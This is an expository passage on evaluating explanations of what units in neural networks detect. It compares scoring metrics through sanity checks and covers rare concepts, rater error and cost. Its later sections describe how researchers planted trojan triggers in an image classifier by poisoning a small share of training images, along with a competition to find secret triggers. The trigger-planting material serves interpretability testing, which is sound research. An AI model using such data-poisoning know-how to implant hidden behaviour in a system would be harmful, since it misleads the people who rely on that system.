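1. In the missing labels test, they delete each correct label with probability one half, as if the name were too narrow.
2. In the extra labels test, they add wrong labels to random images until there are about twice as many labels, as if the name were too broad.

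A good score should fall both times. It passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units in each test. The researchers tried 18 scores on units from image classifiers, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and language models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. Only five scores passed:

- IoU.
- F1, which is 2 × (active images with the concept) / (active images + concept images). It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks names in the same order as IoU.
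- Correlation, the ordinary Pearson correlation between activations and labels.
- Cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It ranks images by how clearly they show the concept. For each active image, it takes the share of images ranked at least as high that also activate the unit, and averages these shares.

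The table gives the results for real units.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of concept images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUC with activations and labels exchanged | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% |
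| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The table counts only drops in the score of more than 0.001, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the score usually rises. Missing labels lowered the AUC by more than 0.0001 for 78 percent of one image classifier's output neurons, but by more than 0.001 for only 21 percent.

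Most failures occur because the concept is rare. Take a unit that matches its concept perfectly, and let γ be the share of images that show the concept. After the tester deletes half the labels, the unit still fires on the images that lost theirs. These now tie with the labelled images, and a tie counts as half a pair, so the AUC drops by

γ / (2(2 − γ))

The drop is 0.17 if half of all images show the concept and 0.00025 if one in a thousand does, as in most of the INVERT experiments. IoU falls from 1 to about 0.5 in both cases.

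Deleting random labels is an artificial way to make a name too narrow. When Oikarinen and colleagues used real subcategories and broader categories instead, the five scores still passed, though IoU and F1 reached only 92 percent with subcategories.

IoU and F1 also did badly in one of the eight experiments. For the output neurons of a network trained on places, their scores fell for only 57 percent of units when labels were missing. This may be because the activation threshold was too strict. Suppose a unit is active on 10 images, all of which show the concept, but 1,000 images show it in total. The IoU is 10/1,000, or 0.0100. If half the labels are missing, it is about 5/505, or 0.0099, so the score barely changes. Correlation avoids this problem because it uses the raw activations.

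Cosine similarity has a different weakness. Adding 1 to all of a unit's activations made the measure almost useless for matching units to their names, even though this change makes no real difference, since the next layer can subtract it.

In a second comparison, the researchers used units with known names, mostly output neurons, and measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of unit and name above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 0.81. The AUC used in CoSy reached 0.76 and the MAD 0.70. Ranking pairs by the share of concept images that activate the unit reached 0.80, almost as much as IoU, even though this score fails the missing labels test. Failing a sanity check may therefore matter less when most of the wrong names are for unrelated things than when the choice is between "dog" and "poodle".

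### A concept in 10 of 10,000 images

Suppose 10 of 10,000 photographs show a concept, and a unit fires equally strongly on those 10 and on 90 others. Each of the 10 has a higher activation than 9,900 of the other photographs and ties with 90, so

AUC = (9,900 + 0.5 × 90) / 9,990 = 0.995

F1 = 2 × 10 / (100 + 10) = 0.18

IoU = 10 / 100 = 0.10

The unit's AUC is nearly perfect, yet the concept is absent from 90 percent of the photographs that activate the unit. Both results are correct because AUC measures how well the unit separates concept images from others, while F1 and IoU also reflect how much of the unit's activity the concept accounts for. Describing the unit therefore requires a score like F1 or IoU.

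With generated images, the tester decides how common the concept is. In the next table, only the number of concept images changes. The unit fires on all of them and on 90 of 9,990 control images.

| Concept images | AUC | Correlation | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Replacing the AUC with F1 or correlation in a test like CoSy wouldn't be enough, because a tester could raise the score just by generating more pictures. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the curve behind the AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of positive to negative cases, but precision does. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision and F1 look too good when positive cases are more common in the test than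 in real use.

This independence is also why the AUC remains useful for comparing detectors. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the widespread view that AUPRC is generally better for comparing models when positive cases are rare. It shows that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. This argument is about choosing between models, so it doesn't contradict the sanity checks, which are about choosing between names for one unit.

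A tester can instead report two rates and state how common the concept is assumed to be. Let h be the share of concept images that activate the unit, f the share of other images that do, and π the assumed frequency. Then

F1 = 2h / (2h + f(1 − π)/π + 1 − h)

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposed fixing the frequency this way, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula for F1. In the example, the true positive rate h is 1 and the false positive rate f is 0.009. F1 is therefore 0.18 if one photograph in a thousand shows the concept and 0.69 if one in a hundred does, regardless of how many pictures the tester generates.

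However, f may be wrong because nobody has labelled the control photographs. If the concept is "mug" and some of the 90 photographs show mugs, the unit should fire on them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images therefore have missing labels from the start. Such tests mostly use the AUC or the MAD, which missing labels hardly affect, but for the same reason these scores can't show that a name is too narrow.

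Their suggested remedy is to use generated pictures only for the share of concept images that activate the unit, and to have people check which of the active photographs show the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares. If the unit fires on 48 of 50 generated mugs, and 10 of its 100 active photographs show a mug, then

F1 = 2 × 0.96 × 0.10 / (0.96 + 0.10) = 0.18

The number of generated pictures no longer inflates the score, and a person has to look at only 100 photographs. The result still depends on whether the unit responds to generated mugs as it does to real ones.

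### Too few images and unreliable raters

Rare concepts also make scores less certain. For an AUC computed from N images, of which a share ρ show the concept, Yan and colleagues give a limit that the error stays below with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) )

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 if half the images show the concept and 0.43 if only 10 do. If the tester tries 1,000 names and wants the limit to hold for all of them at once, δ has to be 1,000 times smaller, which raises the limit for concepts shown in only 10 images to 0.73. Typical errors are smaller than these worst cases, but a limit of 0.43 is of little use for a score where guessing gives 0.5.

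Accuracy, the share of images on which unit and label agree, fails both sanity checks. A unit that never fires has an accuracy of 99.9 percent for a concept that appears in one image in a thousand. Accuracy needed the fewest images to become reliable in simulations by Yan and colleagues, but that is a poor reason to use it given these flaws.

Human raters have trouble with rare concepts too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13 percent among paid online raters. If 10 of 10,000 photographs show a concept, a rater with this error rate would wrongly report it in about 1,300 of the others. Having three people check every image would also cost about $600 for one description of one unit.

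Their solution is to show raters mostly images that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP, a vision-language model, scores highly for the concept. The program then weights each answer to correct for this selection, which gives the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. The weighting is essential. Some earlier studies mixed a unit's top images with random ones without this correction, and the sanity checks showed that even correlation fails the extra labels test on such a sample.

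They also replaced the majority vote with Bayes' rule, which accounts for how likely the concept was before anyone looked. Suppose this probability is 1 percent and each rater is wrong 13 percent of the time. If all three raters report the concept, the probability rises to 75 percent. If only two do, it rises to 6 percent, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions in that comparison came from a method that uses weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat".

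### Planting triggers in a classifier

Even the best score measures only how well activations agree with labels. To check whether a method correctly identifies what a network uses, researchers need a network for which they already know the answer. CoSy's check on output neurons and MAIA's check on artificial units both use known answers, but neither involves a concept hidden inside a working classifier.

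In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 that recognises 1,000 classes. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the picture. To plant them, the researchers changed a small share of the training images or their labels and trained the network for two more rounds. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

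| Trigger | Examples | Change to the training data | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, clownfish | Paste the patch into 1 in 3,000 images and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar fur, wood grain | Restyle 1 in 3,000 images and change the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple | Change the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, choosing ones that already show the object | 31–43% |

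For example, the network learned to label photographs containing forks as "cicada". Half of the patches and styles worked only in images of one class. A green star, for instance, worked only in images of wallets.

The researchers then tested nine tools, two of them new, that search for image features that push the network towards a chosen class. Most tools generate these features from scratch, so they don't need a photograph with the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49 percent of the time, and no tool was generally successful when the trigger was a style. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools together worked slightly better than the best tool alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

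Pictures of what individual hidden neurons respond to were less helpful than pictures for the target class's output neuron, even though Casper and colleagues chose the ten hidden neurons that contributed most to that class. They suspect that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that each of the ten also responds to distracting things. A tester who names only a few important neurons could therefore miss a concept that strongly affects the output.

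They also tried 16 tools that highlight the important pixels in an image. Even when the image contained the trigger, most of these tools often failed to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

### A competition with secret triggers

The same network had four more triggers that the researchers kept secret: spoons, carrots, chairs and potted plants. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to find them and reported the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

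TextCAVs, one of the two complete solutions, is a variant of TCAV that, like Text2Concept, gets its vectors from words instead of example images. It found the triggers by testing a long list of words and picking those to which the altered network was much more sensitive than an ordinary one. This is good evidence that concept vectors made from words can reveal what a network uses. But the comparison with an ordinary network probably helped a lot, and a hospital testing its own X-ray network rarely has a copy without the suspected problem.

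Another entry set a new record on the original 12 trojans. Styles remained hard to identify, perhaps partly because people struggle to recognise a style from a picture of it.

### Other networks with known answers

Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers covering 18 kinds of dependence, including dependence on colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. A setting controls how strong each dependence is. Their program's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores less well when the dependence was weak. The descriptions were also less accurate for unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the program's language model is skewed towards familiar biases.

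A benchmark that lets users adjust the strength of a dependence can show how weak a dependence a method can still find. But the dependence comes from a separate detector added to each classifier, so the benchmark can test methods that use only the output, not methods that search for concepts in a hidden layer.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies methods that turn a finished network into a CBM by adding a layer of named concepts. It checks the layer itself on Elements, where the true concepts are known. High task accuracy did not guarantee faithful concepts, and several methods did only slightly better with meaningful concepts than with random ones. Tests of a CBM should therefore include a version with random concepts as a baseline.

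### Whether planted concepts resemble learned ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to be strongly linked to the wrong answer, so finding them may be much easier than finding a real fault. *EX-RAY* (2021) compared planted triggers with similar weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and found the planted ones easier to remove. This suggests that success on planted triggers overstates how well a method would do on an ordinary network.

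In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. This argument makes planted triggers look more realistic, but it doesn't show that typical triggers are as weak as typical learned features. In fact, their detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

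That assumption doesn't fit all the triggers in the ResNet-50. The natural-object triggers worked less than half the time, and one competition team found that pictures generated for the target class tended to show its ordinary features instead of the trigger. These triggers are also the most realistic, because the researchers changed only the labels, not the photographs. Ordinary networks learn to associate forks with food in much the same way. A method that finds the fork therefore provides better evidence than one that finds only the smiley.

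Planting a trigger also doesn't show where the network encodes it. The ResNet-50 may already have responded to forks before the extra training, in which case the training only had to connect forks to "cicada". The benchmark can therefore test whether the output depends on forks, but not whether a particular unit is dedicated to them.

Planted triggers mainly reveal what a method misses. To measure how often it raises false alarms, a tester needs a concept that the network is known not to use, like the microscope artefact that Rane and colleagues kept out of their training photographs. A hospital could check for both errors with a copy of its X-ray network. It could paste one small marker mostly onto training images of a single disease, and another equally often onto images of every kind. After training the copy, it would add and remove each marker in new X-rays to confirm that only the first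 changes the diagnosis. A reliable test should then report that the network uses the first marker and not the second. Repeating this with weaker links between the first marker and the disease would show how strongly the network must depend on the marker before the test detects it.
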